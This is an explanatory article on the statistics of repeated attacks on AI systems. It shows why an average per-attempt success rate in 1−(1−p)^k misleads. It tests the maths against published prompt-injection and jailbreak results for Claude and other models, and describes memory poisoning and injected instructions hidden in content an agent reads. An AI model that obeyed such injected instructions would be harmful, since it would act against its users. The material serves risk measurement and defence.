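# Using an average success rate to estimate whether a repeated AI attack eventually succeeds

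## The repeated-attempt formula and why an average rate misleads it

The repeated-attempt formula gives the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the formula is 1−(1−p)^k. Risk analysts apply it to attacks on AI systems because an attacker can automate an attack and send it thousands of times.

The available value for p is usually an average. A tester runs an attack against a few hundred targets, divides successes by attempts and reports, say, 1%. Putting that 1% into the formula gives the right answer if the attack works equally well on every target. If it works often on some targets and hardly ever on others, or if nobody knows how well it works on the target in question, the result usually differs from what you get by applying the formula to each possible value of p and averaging the results. At hundreds or thousands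 of attempts, the difference can be very large.

### Deriving the formula

Let p be the per-attempt success rate, the probability that one attempt succeeds against a given target under given conditions. Let k be the attempt budget, the number of attempts the attacker makes. Each attempt fails with probability 1−p, so if attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1−p)^k. Eventual success means that at least one of the k attempts succeeds, so its probability is 1−(1−p)^k.

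At p = 1%, the formula gives 9.6% for 10 attempts, 63.4% for 100 and 99.996% for 1,000. For small p, the result depends largely on k×p, the expected number of successes. When k×p is far below 1, the probability of eventual success is close to k×p. It is about 63% at k×p = 1 and above 99% by k×p = 5.

The derivation assumes that every attempt has the same p and that the outcome of one attempt does not affect the next. Real systems can break either condition. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) applies the formula to AI agents that keep a memory between sessions. In that paper, p is the probability that one interaction with outside content leaves a poisoned entry that the agent may later retrieve, and k is the number of such interactions. For any fixed p above zero, the probability of at least one poisoned entry approaches 1 as k grows. The paper presents this as a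 stylized model with no detection or deletion, and explicitly not as a general estimate of deployment risk, because filters, checks on where content came from, and deletion can all interrupt the attack.

Those caveats concern defences that change the odds during an attack. Using an average can mislead even when the odds stay the same, because p can be constant throughout an attack and still be unknown.

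### Unknown rates and changing rates

Nuclear engineers have standard terms for these two kinds of uncertainty, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines in NUREG-1855, its guidance on uncertainty in risk assessments, revised in 2017. Aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the events themselves, and more knowledge of the system doesn't reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge about the system or the model of it. The NRC training slides *Uncertainty and Uncertainties* illustrate both with a safety relief valve. The number of times the valve will operate before it fails is aleatory, while the true value of its failure rate is epistemic, because more operating data would allow a more precise estimate.

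The same distinction applies to an attack. If a tester knows that p is exactly 1%, whether the next attempt will succeed is still a matter of chance, and that uncertainty is aleatory. If the tester knows only that 20 attempts have failed, the true rate might be 1% or 0.01%. This uncertainty is epistemic, because a few thousand more attempts would greatly reduce it.

Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty usually occur together. Li's *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (2026) gives the example of wind on a building. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its statistics from historical records, so their description of the randomness is itself uncertain. The boundary between the two kinds also depends on who is asking. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) calls an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or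 a better model, and aleatory otherwise. The NRC slides give a similar example of a crack in a weld. The local copper content can be treated as random when the weld's location is randomly sampled, but for one specific weld it is a fact that an inspector could in principle find out.

The calculation for repeated attacks depends on whether the success rate, p, is shared across attempts or redrawn for each one. A shared p stays the same for every attempt in a campaign, even if nobody knows its value. This is the case when an attacker sends the same forbidden request to the same model 1,000 times. A redrawn p takes a new value for each attempt, as when an attacker picks a new request at random from a large collection every time, because some requests are easier to get through than others.

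*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) works through both cases for jailbreaks, attacks that get a model to answer a harmful request it should refuse. If every attempt targets a freshly sampled request, each attempt has the same overall probability of success, μ, the mean of p. The probability of at least one success in k attempts is then exactly 1−(1−μ)^k, because the rates on different attempts are independent draws, so the average of the product (1−p₁)(1−p₂)…(1−p_k) equals the product of the averages, (1−μ)^k.

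If all k attempts target one request, each fails with the same unknown probability 1−p. The probability that they all fail is then the average of (1−p)^k over the possible values of p, not (1−μ)^k. The NRC slides give the same rule for a coin whose probability of heads is uncertain. The probability of any result is the ordinary binomial probability, averaged over the distribution of the unknown probability of heads. For attacks, this means computing 1−(1−p)^k for each possible p and then averaging the results.

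### Five possible rates

Suppose, for example, that p is equally likely to be 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The mean is 2.2% and the median is 0.1%. The attacker picks one target and stays with it, so p is the same for every attempt.

If the five values represent five equally common kinds of target, the average of the formula is the expected share of targets on which the attacker eventually succeeds. The same calculation gives the probability of eventual success against a single target if the values are instead five guesses about that target.

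The table compares that average with two plug-in estimates, each found by putting a single number for p into the repeated-attempt formula.

| Attempt budget | True average | Mean (2.2%) plugged in | Median (0.1%) plugged in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.2% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 15.2% | 20.1% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 34.8% | 89.4% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 54.7% | about 100% | 63.2% |
| 10,000 | 74.5% | 100% | about 100% |

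For one attempt, the average success rate is exactly the probability of success. For 100 attempts, using the average in the formula gives 89.4%, but the correct figure is 34.8%. For 1,000 attempts, it gives nearly 100%, but the true probability is only slightly above 50%.

Under a shared p, every failure is evidence that the target is a hard one, and the plug-in estimate ignores that evidence. Before the first attempt, the probability of success on that attempt is 2.2%. After 100 failures in a row, the 10% rate is almost ruled out, since it would produce such a run about once in 38,000 campaigns, and the 1% rate has become much less likely. Updating the five probabilities by Bayes' rule puts the chance of success on attempt 101 at about 0.14%. The plug-in estimate still uses 2.2%, which would be correct if p were redrawn for each attempt, because past failures would then give no information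 about the next target.

### Why the mean gives too high an answer

The general result behind the table is Jensen's inequality. A function is concave if its graph bends downwards, like a cap. For such a function, the average of its values is never greater than its value at the average of its inputs.

The second derivative shows which way the repeated-attempt formula bends. Write f(p) = 1−(1−p)^k. Differentiating once gives

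f′(p) = k(1−p)^(k−1)

and differentiating again gives

f″(p) = −k(k−1)(1−p)^(k−2).

For k above 1 and p below 1, every factor after the minus sign is positive, so f″ is negative and f is concave. For k = 1, f″ is zero and f is a straight line, so the first row of the table has no error in the mean column. For every larger k, the plug-in estimate at the mean is too high whenever p is shared and has more than one possible value.

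The curve bends because the probability of success cannot exceed 100%. In the five-rate example, an attack on a target with p = 10% has a 99.5% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. Raising that target's rate to 20% would barely change this probability, but it would nearly double the mean. Using the mean in the formula effectively spreads the increase over the harder targets, where it would have made a large difference.

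The Jensen gap measures the error. Here it is the plug-in estimate at the mean minus the true average, so an overstatement is positive. *Bounds on the Jensen gap, and implications for mean-concentrated distributions* (Gao, Sitharam and Roitberg, 2017) uses the opposite sign, defining the gap as the average of the function minus the function at the average. In the five-rate example, the gap is 5.0 percentage points at 10 attempts, 54.6 at 100, 45.3 at 1,000 and 25.5 at 10,000, computed from unrounded figures. The gap must start at zero and, provided no target is completely immune, eventually approach zero again, because the estimate and the true average both approach 100% with enough attempts.

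When all attempts share the same p, using the mean in a concave formula overstates the risk, while using it in a convex one would understate it. If p is redrawn independently for each attempt, using the mean introduces no error.

### The exact limits

How wrong can the plug-in estimate be if the mean is all that anyone knows? Jensen's inequality supplies the upper limit on the true average, 1−(1−μ)^k. The lower limit is simpler. Making k attempts can never be worse than making one, so f(p) is at least p for every p, and the average of f(p) is at least μ. Together:

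μ ≤ true average ≤ 1−(1−μ)^k.

With μ = 1% and k = 1,000, the truth can be anywhere from 1% to 99.996%.

Both ends of the range are possible. If every target has p = 1%, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 99.996%. If every attempt succeeds against one target in 100 and none succeeds against the other 99, the mean is still 1%, but repeating the attack on the same target doesn't help, so the chance stays at 1% for any number of attempts. Values in between are also possible. If half the targets have p = 2% and the rest are immune, the mean is again 1%, but 1,000 attempts are almost certain to succeed against any vulnerable target, so the chance is 50%.

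Feng and colleagues point out that some harmful requests may be immune to a given combination of attacker, model and judge, for instance because a filter always catches them. If a fraction π of requests is immune, the share that eventually succeeds levels off at 1−π, however many attempts the attacker makes. The average success rate μ shows only that π is at most 1−μ, so an average of 1% is compatible with anywhere from 0% to 99% of requests being immune.

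The limits also cap the overstatement factor, which is the plug-in estimate divided by the true average. The probability of at least one success in k attempts cannot exceed the sum of the k separate probabilities, so the plug-in estimate is at most kμ. The true average is at least μ, so the ratio is at most k. Since no probability exceeds 1, the ratio is also at most 1/μ, which is the tighter limit when μ is greater than 1/k. With μ = 1%, for example, the plug-in estimate is at most 100 times the true average, even at a million attempts.

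The plug-in estimate can be too high by a factor close to k only when the average success rate μ is very low. For example, if μ is one in a million and k is 1,000, the plug-in estimate is just under 0.1%. If the attack always works on one target in a million and never works on the rest, the true figure is 0.0001%, so the estimate is too high by a factor of almost 1,000.

Any further information about the spread narrows the range. If an analyst is confident that no target has a rate above some ceiling m, the lower limit rises. Because f is concave and starts at zero, f(p)/p falls as p rises, so f(p) is at least p×f(m)/m for every target. Averaging over targets raises the lower limit from μ to μ×f(m)/m. With a mean of 1%, a ceiling of 10% and 1,000 attempts, the lower limit rises from 1% to 10%. The ceiling rules out the most uneven distributions of rates, but the range is still wide.

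### When the spread is small

If the rates all lie close to the mean, a short calculation gives the Jensen gap approximately. Expand f around μ to second order:

f(p) ≈ f(μ) + f′(μ)(p−μ) + ½f″(μ)(p−μ)².

On averaging, the middle term vanishes, because deviations from the mean average to zero, and the squared deviations average to the variance of p. Subtracting the result from f(μ) leaves

gap ≈ ½k(k−1)(1−μ)^(k−2)·Var(p).

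The approximation is exact for two attempts, where the gap equals the variance of p. It also works well for more attempts when the rates are close together. If p is equally likely to be 0.9% or 1.1% and the attacker makes 100 attempts, the approximate and true gaps are both 0.185 percentage points, which is small enough that the plug-in estimate is fine for practical purposes.

The approximation becomes unreliable in the five-rate example as the number of attempts grows. The variance of the rates is about 0.00153, a standard deviation of 3.9%. At 10 attempts, the approximation gives a gap of 5.7 percentage points, close to the true gap of 5.0. At 100 attempts, it overshoots, giving 83.5 points when the true gap is 54.6. At 1,000 attempts, it gives almost no gap, about 0.00001 points, when the true gap is 45.3. An analyst who used it to check the plug-in estimate at 1,000 attempts would wrongly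 conclude that the estimate was accurate.

As a rough test, a second-order expansion can be trusted if k times the standard deviation of p is well below 1. For small rates, the formula curves mostly over a range of p about 1/k wide, and the expansion is reliable only within that range. In the tightly bunched example, k times the standard deviation is 0.1. In the five-rate example, it is 0.39 at 10 attempts, 3.9 at 100 and 39 at 1,000.

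Gao and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of functions, the gap shrinks to zero as a distribution concentrates around its mean, and they bound how slowly it can shrink. They also show that a measure of typical spread may not be enough to bound the gap. Their example is a distribution with most of its probability exactly at the mean and the rest divided between two points far out on either side. For some functions, the gap can then be arbitrarily large relative to the lower-order measures of spread.

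The repeated-attempt formula is better behaved than those functions because p must stay between 0 and 1. Its second derivative is at most k(k−1) in magnitude, so the gap is at most ½k(k−1)·Var(p). But this bound stops being useful quite early, exceeding 100% from 37 attempts onwards in the five-rate example.

Even the mean and variance together don't determine the chance of eventual success when the attacker can make many attempts. A population in which 24.4% of targets have p = 9.1% and the rest are immune has, up to rounding, the same mean and variance as the five-rate example. After 10 attempts, the expected share of targets broken is 15.0% in this population and 15.2% in the five-rate example. After 1,000 attempts, the shares are 24.4% and 54.7%. They differ because many targets in the five-rate example have tiny but nonzero success rates, which barely affect the mean or variance.

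### Mean or median

In the five-rate example, the highest rate contributes 90% of the mean, so an analyst might prefer the median, 0.1%, as a more typical value. Estimates based on the median, shown in the last column of the table, are far too low for small numbers of attempts (1.0% instead of 15.2% at 10 attempts) and too high for large numbers (63.2% instead of 54.7% at 1,000). They change from too low to too high at roughly 730 attempts.

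This happens because different targets matter at different budgets. At 10 attempts, 86% of the true average comes from the target with the 10% rate, which the median doesn't take into account. At 10,000 attempts, the three targets with the highest rates each have a nearly 100% chance of at least one success, and the two with the lowest rates, which the median also leaves out, keep the average below 100%.

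Plugging the median p into the formula gives the median probability of eventual success, because f rises with p. So 63.2% is the probability of eventual success against the median target after 1,000 attempts. That figure reasonably describes a typical target, but it is the wrong one to use for the chance of success against a target picked at random, or for the expected number of successful attacks across a population.

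No single value of p works for every number of attempts. If we solve the formula for p, the value that reproduces the true average falls from 2.2% for one attempt to 1.6% for 10, 0.43% for 100, 0.079% for 1,000 and 0.014% for 10,000. An analyst who tuned p to match results at 10 attempts and then used it for 10,000 would be using a rate more than 100 times too high.

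## Prompt-injection tests at 1, 10, 100 and 200 attempts

A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. If the attack works, the agent carries out the instruction as though its user had given it.

AI developers test their models against prompt injection and publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. A few cards give both the success rate per attempt and the share of test scenarios that an attacker eventually broke, so readers can check the repeated-attempt formula against measurements. Almost all the usable figures come from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. VentureBeat, covering the card for Claude Opus 4.8, noted that other developers don't break down their prompt-injection results by the kind of software the agent uses.

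### Measured rates and plug-in estimates

The tests with the most attempts use Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Shade gets 200 attempts at each scenario, a simulated task with a harmful goal for it to reach. In November 2025, Anthropic reported Shade's success rates against Claude Opus 4.5 at 1 and 200 attempts, both in coding and in computer use, where the model works through a graphical interface. The 200-attempt figure is the share of attack goals for which at least one attempt succeeded, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. That card also includes results from a browser test with ten attempts at each of 389 scenarios.

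Gray Swan's own benchmarks instead replay attacks that people wrote for its public competitions, selected because they worked on several models. For the older benchmark, Agent Red Teaming, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates against Opus 4.5 of 4.7% at 1 attempt, 33.6% at 10 and 63% at 100. Anthropic published two sets of results from this benchmark, one for hidden instructions alone and one that also counts attacks typed directly by a malicious user. The Decoder's figures probably belong to the combined set, because Anthropic later put the rate for hidden instructions alone at 16.5% after 100 attempts. However, Gray Swan had corrected some grading errors in the meantime, which may explain part of the gap.

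The newer benchmark, Indirect Prompt Injection, stops at 15 attempts. Anthropic reported its results in the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which also includes new Shade tests, and in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published that September.

The last column of the table shows the result of putting the per-attempt rate into the repeated-attempt formula. "Thinking" means the model reasons at length before it acts.

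| Model and test | Attempts | Per-attempt rate | Measured eventual success | Plug-in estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.5, Shade, coding, extended thinking | 200 | 0.3% | 10.0% | 45% |
| Opus 4.5, Shade, coding, standard thinking | 200 | 0.7% | 17.5% | 75% |
| Opus 4.5, Shade, computer use, standard thinking | 200 | 0.71% | 28.6% | 76% |
| Opus 5, Shade, coding, with thinking | 200 | 0.56% | 32.5% | 67% |
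| Opus 5, Shade, computer use, with thinking | 200 | 0.54% | 7.1% | 66% |
| Opus 4.5, Agent Red Teaming | 10 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Agent Red Teaming | 100 | 4.7% | 63.0% | 99% |
| Opus 4.5, browser, extended thinking | 10 | 6.40% | 18.8% | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Indirect Prompt Injection | 15 | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |
| Opus 4.8, Indirect Prompt Injection | 15 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Opus 5, Indirect Prompt Injection | 15 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
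| Fable 5.1, Indirect Prompt Injection | 15 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The plug-in estimate is too high in every row. In the 200-attempt tests, it is 2 to 9 times the measured figure. For the Claude models at 15 attempts, it is too high by a third to a half, and rounding could account for some or all of that difference.

### A vulnerable minority

The coding results for Opus 4.5 would arise if Shade had a 3% chance of success per attempt in 4 of 40 scenarios and no chance in the other 36. The average success rate would then be 0.3% per attempt. Within 200 attempts, Shade would break each of the four vulnerable scenarios with probability 99.8%, so the expected share of scenarios broken is just under 10%, and Anthropic measured 10.0%. With standard thinking, seven vulnerable scenarios at 4% each would give the reported rates of 0.7% per attempt and 17.5% within 200 attempts.

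Anthropic didn't state the number of scenarios in the Opus 4.5 card, so 40 is also an inference. Every 200-attempt coding result in that card is a multiple of 2.5%, which is consistent with 40 scenarios, and Anthropic's later cards list 40 scenarios for coding and 14 for computer use.

The low figure of 10%, or four of the 40 scenarios, is unlikely to be luck. If all 40 scenarios had the same 0.3% rate and every attempt were independent, Shade would break about 18 of them on average. Even if the true rate were 0.25%, the lowest that rounds to 0.3%, the chance of breaking four or fewer would be about 1 in 26,000.

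The computer-use results for Opus 5 show a vulnerable minority directly. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and Anthropic reported that 0.54% of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, which is 15 attempts. All 15 were in one scenario, where the success rate was 7.5%, and all 2,600 attempts in the other 13 failed. The plug-in estimate applies the 0.54% average to every scenario, so it predicts that Shade would break about nine of them.

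Two models can also have the same average success rate but differ in how many scenarios can be broken. In coding, Opus 4.5 with extended thinking and Claude Sonnet 5 with thinking both have a per-attempt rate of 0.3%, so the plug-in estimate is 45% for both. Shade broke 10% of the scenarios against Opus 4.5 and 7 of 40, or 17.5%, against Sonnet 5.

The Agent Red Teaming results allow a slightly harder test because they also include a figure for 10 attempts. If 63% of targets are equally vulnerable and the rest are immune, the vulnerable targets need a success rate of about 7.5% per attempt to match the 4.7% average. Fitted only to the figures for 1 and 100 attempts, this model predicts 34.0% at 10 attempts, close to the measured 33.6%. The plug-in estimate at 10 attempts, 38%, is also fairly close. It becomes too high later, when the attacker has broken most of the vulnerable targets and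 further attempts add few successes.

These results don't show that the remaining targets are immune. If each of the 36 unbroken coding scenarios had a success rate of 0.01% per attempt instead of zero, Shade would still have had an almost even chance of getting no successes in its 7,200 attempts on them. At that rate, 10,000 attempts per scenario would break about 67% of all 40 scenarios, compared with 10% if the 36 were immune.

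The browser test has many more scenarios, so its results depend less on a few unusual ones. Against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, 6.40% of attempts succeeded, and the attacker succeeded at least once in 18.8% of the 389 scenarios. Within those scenarios, roughly one in three attempts succeeded. At that rate, ten attempts are nearly always enough, which is why the plug-in estimate is already more than twice the measured 18.8%.

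### Why 15 attempts can be too few to show the error

On the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, the plug-in estimate for Opus 5 is 3.0% and the measured figure is 2.0%. Anthropic rounded the single-attempt rate to 0.2%, so the unrounded rate could be anywhere from 0.15% to 0.25%. The plug-in estimate could therefore range from 2.2%, about a tenth above the measured figure, to 3.7%, nearly twice the measured figure. Rounding matters less for Opus 4.8, which has a single-attempt rate of 0.5%. Its plug-in estimate could range from 6.5% to 7.9%, clearly above the measured 5.5%.

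For Fable 5.1, the headline rate of 0.1% gives a plug-in estimate of 1.5% at 15 attempts, compared with a measured 1.0%. But Anthropic also reported the underlying counts, 5 successes in 7,124 runs, which give a rate of 0.07%. With that rate, the formula gives 0.7% at 10 attempts and 1.0% at 15, and both match the measured results to the last published digit. The apparent error in the table therefore very likely comes from rounding the rate to 0.1%.

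The formula matches the results even though some scenarios are harder than others. Within 15 attempts, the attacks on Fable 5.1 had a 4.1% chance of succeeding in computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. The formula still works because so few attempts succeed. When k×p is small on every target, the formula is almost a straight line in p, so using the average introduces almost no error.

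The plug-in estimate is accurate only if k×p is small on the weak targets, and a budget of 15 attempts doesn't guarantee this. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a single-attempt rate of 3.1% on the July version of the benchmark. The plug-in estimate for 15 attempts is 38%, nearly twice the measured 20.0%, and rounding in the 3.1% rate changes the estimate by only half a percentage point in either direction. Some of the attacks must work on Sol far more often than 3.1% of the time.

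### Attackers that improve

The comparison so far has used a fixed per-attempt success rate for each scenario. An adaptive attacker learns from its failures, so its first attempt should be less likely to succeed than its later ones. Using the first-attempt rate in the formula would then understate the risk.

Suppose an attacker's success rate on one scenario rises in a straight line from 0.3% on the first attempt to 3% on the 200th. The chance of at least one success in the 200 attempts is 96%. The plug-in estimate is 45% if it uses the first attempt's success rate, and 96% if it uses the average over all 200 attempts, 1.65%.

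For a given average rate, the product of the 200 failure probabilities is largest when all the rates are equal. The plug-in estimate at the average can therefore be too low but never too high. At rates this small the error hardly matters, and in the example it is about 0.02 percentage points. Differences in rates between scenarios cause a far larger error in the opposite direction.

The "1 attempt" column in Anthropic's card for Opus 4.5 is probably an average over all the attempts that Shade made, although Anthropic described it as the rate for an attacker who gets a single try. One try at each of the 14 computer-use scenarios could only give a multiple of 7.1%, but the reported rates are 0.71% without safeguards and 0.32% with them, or 20 and 9 successes in 2,800 attempts. Anthropic's more recent cards label the column as an average over all attempts.

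If so, the published rates already include the effect of whatever Shade learned, and learning can't explain why the plug-in estimates are too high. If the published rates are first-attempt rates, the case for a vulnerable minority is stronger, because learning would have pushed the measured results above the plug-in estimates, and the measured results are far below them.

A different effect of adaptation could explain part of the gap. An attacker who finds an injection that works can use it again. If Shade failed 150 times in a scenario and then succeeded on half of the remaining 50 attempts, it would record 25 successes and a rate of 12.5%, but only one broken scenario. Part of the clustering in the Opus 4.5 results might come from such repeated successes rather than from differences in how hard the scenarios are.

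The September tests are less open to this objection. Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models and then, as Anthropic reported, ran it "unchanged" against the newer ones. That should limit how much Shade learns during the test, although Anthropic still says that attackers refine their attacks in it. The gap remains in these tests, with a plug-in estimate of 45% and a measured rate of 17.5% for Sonnet 5 with thinking.

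### Few scenarios and changing conditions

One more broken scenario raises the result by 2.5 percentage points in a test with 40 scenarios and by 7.1 points in a test with 14. In the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic reported that extra safeguards cut the per-attempt success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in computer use from 14.2% to 9.1%, with extended thinking on. The share of scenarios broken rose from 85.7% to 92.9%, but that is a difference of only one scenario, from 12 to 13 out of 14.

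With so few scenarios, the measured figures have wide confidence intervals. If the scenarios are a random sample from a larger population, the 95% interval is 2.8% to 23.7% for 4 broken scenarios out of 40, and 8.4% to 58.1% for 4 out of 14. The plug-in estimates of 45% and 76% are above their respective intervals, so we can still conclude that they are too high, but the size of the error is much less certain.

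Test conditions also change between cards. In July, Shade succeeded in 0.56% of its coding attempts against Opus 5 and broke 13 of 40 scenarios. In September, Anthropic reported 2.68% and 27 of 40 for the same model. The results probably rose because the September test included a safeguard that sends some requests to the older Opus 4.8, which answered 57% of the requests meant for Opus 5. None of Sonnet 5's requests went to another model, and its results with thinking enabled hardly changed.

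The effect is even larger for Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the coding requests sent to Fable 5.1, and 9.77% of the attacks on those requests succeeded. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The overall rate of 9.26% therefore almost entirely measures the older model, and an analyst who used it as p for Fable 5.1 alone would have the wrong value even if they applied the formula correctly.

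Anthropic doesn't present these rates as estimates of real-world risk. It calls the Shade tests deliberately permissive because the attacker trains on the same scenarios it is tested on and gets many attempts at each. The tests probably overstate the risk, since real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Anthropic also warns that fixed collections of attacks can make a model look safer than it is, because they contain no new attacks.

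The September card includes a stronger version of Shade, which Gray Swan trained for longer on a wider range of attacks. Without the extra safeguard that scans for injected instructions, this version succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 with thinking and broke all 40 coding scenarios. The older version had failed 200 times in a row in 13 of those scenarios, which made them look immune even though a stronger attacker could break them. Against Sonnet 5 with thinking, the stronger version succeeded in 19.47% of attempts and broke 36 of 40 scenarios, or 90%. The plug-in estimate is effectively 100%, only 10 percentage points too high, because almost every scenario is vulnerable to this version.

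Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it roughly matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the card.

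## Why average failure falls slowly across many targets

Against one target with a fixed success rate, the probability that every attempt fails falls exponentially. At a success rate of 1%, it halves every 69 attempts. When targets have different success rates, the average of this probability falls much more slowly, because the attack soon succeeds on the easy targets and leaves mostly hard ones. The 200-attempt prompt-injection tests had too few scenarios to show the shape of this decline, which is clearer in experiments with more than 100 items and up to 10,000 attempts on each.

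### Exponential on each item, slower on average

In 2024, Brown and colleagues had language models try mathematics problems thousands of times, and in unrelated experiments Hughes and colleagues made thousands of attempts to jailbreak models. In both cases, the average failure probability after k attempts fell roughly as a power law, which means in proportion to k^−b for some constant b. Each doubling of the attempts then multiplies the failure probability by 2^−b. With b = 0.3, each doubling cuts it by about a fifth.

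In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) asked how average failure could follow a power law if failure on each item falls exponentially. They reanalysed the results of Pythia, a family of small research models, on 128 mathematics problems, and of the frontier models of 2024 on 159 harmful requests. On each problem or request, failure fell exponentially with the number of attempts. Average failure across items followed a power law for every model except Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta.

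Their curves show the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which is close to the failure rate once failures are rare. At 90% success, for example, the negative logarithm is 0.105 and the failure rate is 0.1. The fitted exponent b rises with model size from 0.194 to 0.370 for the Pythia models. On the harmful requests, it ranges from 0.256 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.492 for GPT-4o Mini.

These exponents imply large errors in the plug-in estimate. The fitted curve for Gemini 1.5 Pro gives an average success rate of 0.18% for one attempt, 34% for 1,000 and 55% for 10,000. Putting 0.18% into the repeated-attempt formula instead gives 84% for 1,000 attempts and practically 100% for 10,000. The 0.18% is rough because the curve may fit less well at a single attempt, but no plausible correction would explain the difference.

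The exponential result for individual items is weaker evidence than it looks. Schaeffer and colleagues counted the successes on each item and used a standard estimator to estimate the chance that a random subset of k attempts contains at least one, rather than running separate campaigns of 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts. That estimator produces a nearly exponential curve for any item with a few successes, whether or not the attempts were independent. This probably doesn't matter for the mathematics problems, because the 10,000 attempts on each were independent. In the jailbreak data, sampling ran in batches of 60 and stopped once an attempt succeeded, which the researchers treat as a second-order complication.

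### Why success rates near zero control the curve

After k attempts, the attack has almost certainly succeeded on targets with p well above 1/k and is very unlikely to have succeeded on those with p well below 1/k. The average failure probability is therefore roughly the share of targets with p below 1/k. In the earlier example with five equally likely rates, each tenfold increase in attempts made success almost certain for targets with about one more of those rates, so average failure dropped by about 20 percentage points.

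For the average failure rate to follow a power law, the share of targets with p below x must shrink as a power of x as x approaches zero. Schaeffer and colleagues state this in terms of the density of p, which describes how concentrated targets are around each success rate. They prove that the average failure rate follows a power law with exponent b if the density near zero behaves like p^(b−1). They also prove the converse under mild conditions.

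The "if" half takes a few lines. Write f(p) for the density, so that

average failure = ∫ (1−p)^k f(p) dp, with p running from 0 to 1.

For large k, (1−p)^k is close to e^(−kp), and it is negligible unless p is of the order of 1/k or smaller. Only the density near zero matters, so we can replace f(p) with C·p^(b−1). Substituting u = kp gives

average failure ≈ C·k^(−b) ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du = C·Γ(b)·k^(−b),

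where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions and satisfies Γ(n) = (n−1)! for whole numbers. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) reaches the same result by the same change of variable.

The exponent b describes how densely the targets' success rates cluster near zero. At b = 1 the density is flat there, so halving x halves the share of targets with rates below x. At b = 0.1 the density rises steeply towards zero, and halving x reduces that share by only 7%. When b is above 1, the density thins out towards zero and average failure falls faster.

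The "only if" half assumes that no targets are completely immune and that the density is well behaved near zero. Both halves concern the limit of large k. A curve that looks straight on logarithmic axes up to 10,000 attempts is consistent with a power-law density, but it gives little information about targets with success rates far below one in 10,000.

On this account, Llama 3 8B was the exception because it had no such group of hard requests. The attack succeeded on every request within the sampling budget, and average failure fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues give a simple example of the same effect. If success rates are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, average failure after k attempts falls as 1/k. If they are spread evenly between a positive minimum and a maximum, it eventually falls exponentially, because each attempt has at least that minimum chance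 of success, even on the hardest target.

Real targets may not share the distribution found in these tests. The researchers suspect that power laws appear partly because people design benchmarks with a wide spread of difficulty, and partly because striking patterns attract attention. An analyst assessing a company's deployed systems has no particular reason to expect the same exponent, or a power law at all.

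### The Beta distribution

The Beta distribution is a convenient model for a success rate that varies between targets. It covers the range from 0 to 1 and has two positive parameters, α and β, with mean α/(α+β). Its density is

f(p) = p^(α−1) (1−p)^(β−1) / B(α,β), where B(α,β) = Γ(α)Γ(β)/Γ(α+β).

The constant B(α,β) is the integral of p^(α−1)(1−p)^(β−1), so the total probability is 1. Near p = 0, the density is roughly proportional to p^(α−1), so α corresponds to the exponent b.

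Multiplying the density by (1−p)^k only changes β to β+k, so the average failure probability has a closed form:

average of (1−p)^k = B(α,β+k)/B(α,β) = Γ(α+β)Γ(β+k) / [Γ(β)Γ(α+β+k)].

For large k, Γ(β+k)/Γ(α+β+k) is close to k^(−α), so average failure falls as k^(−α).

A more intuitive way to derive the formula is to go one attempt at a time. After j failures in a row on one target, Bayes' rule turns a Beta(α,β) distribution into Beta(α,β+j), whose mean, α/(α+β+j), is the chance that the next attempt succeeds. Under Beta(1,99), that chance is 1% on the first attempt, 0.5% after 100 failures and 0.09% after 1,000. Multiplying the failure chances for all k attempts gives the closed form. Because the chance of success after j failures shrinks roughly as α/j, the logarithm of the failure probability falls by about α(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k) over k attempts. That sum grows like the logarithm of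 k, so the failure probability falls roughly as k^(−α). If p were fixed, every attempt would subtract the same amount from the logarithm, and the failure probability would fall exponentially.

### Two distributions with the same 1% average

Beta(1,99) and Beta(0.1,9.9) both have a mean of 1%. Under Beta(1,99), the median target has a success rate of 0.7%, not far below the mean. Under Beta(0.1,9.9), the median is about 0.006%, and the roughly 18% of targets with rates above 1% pull the average up.

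For Beta(1,99), the average probability that all k attempts fail simplifies to 99/(99+k). The table shows the probability of eventual success when every attempt goes to the same randomly chosen target.

| Attempts | Plug-in estimate at 1% | Beta(1,99) | Beta(0.1,9.9) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 50.3% | 21.7% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 91.0% | 37.3% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 99.0% | 50.2% |
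| 1,000,000 | 100% | 99.99% | 68.6% |

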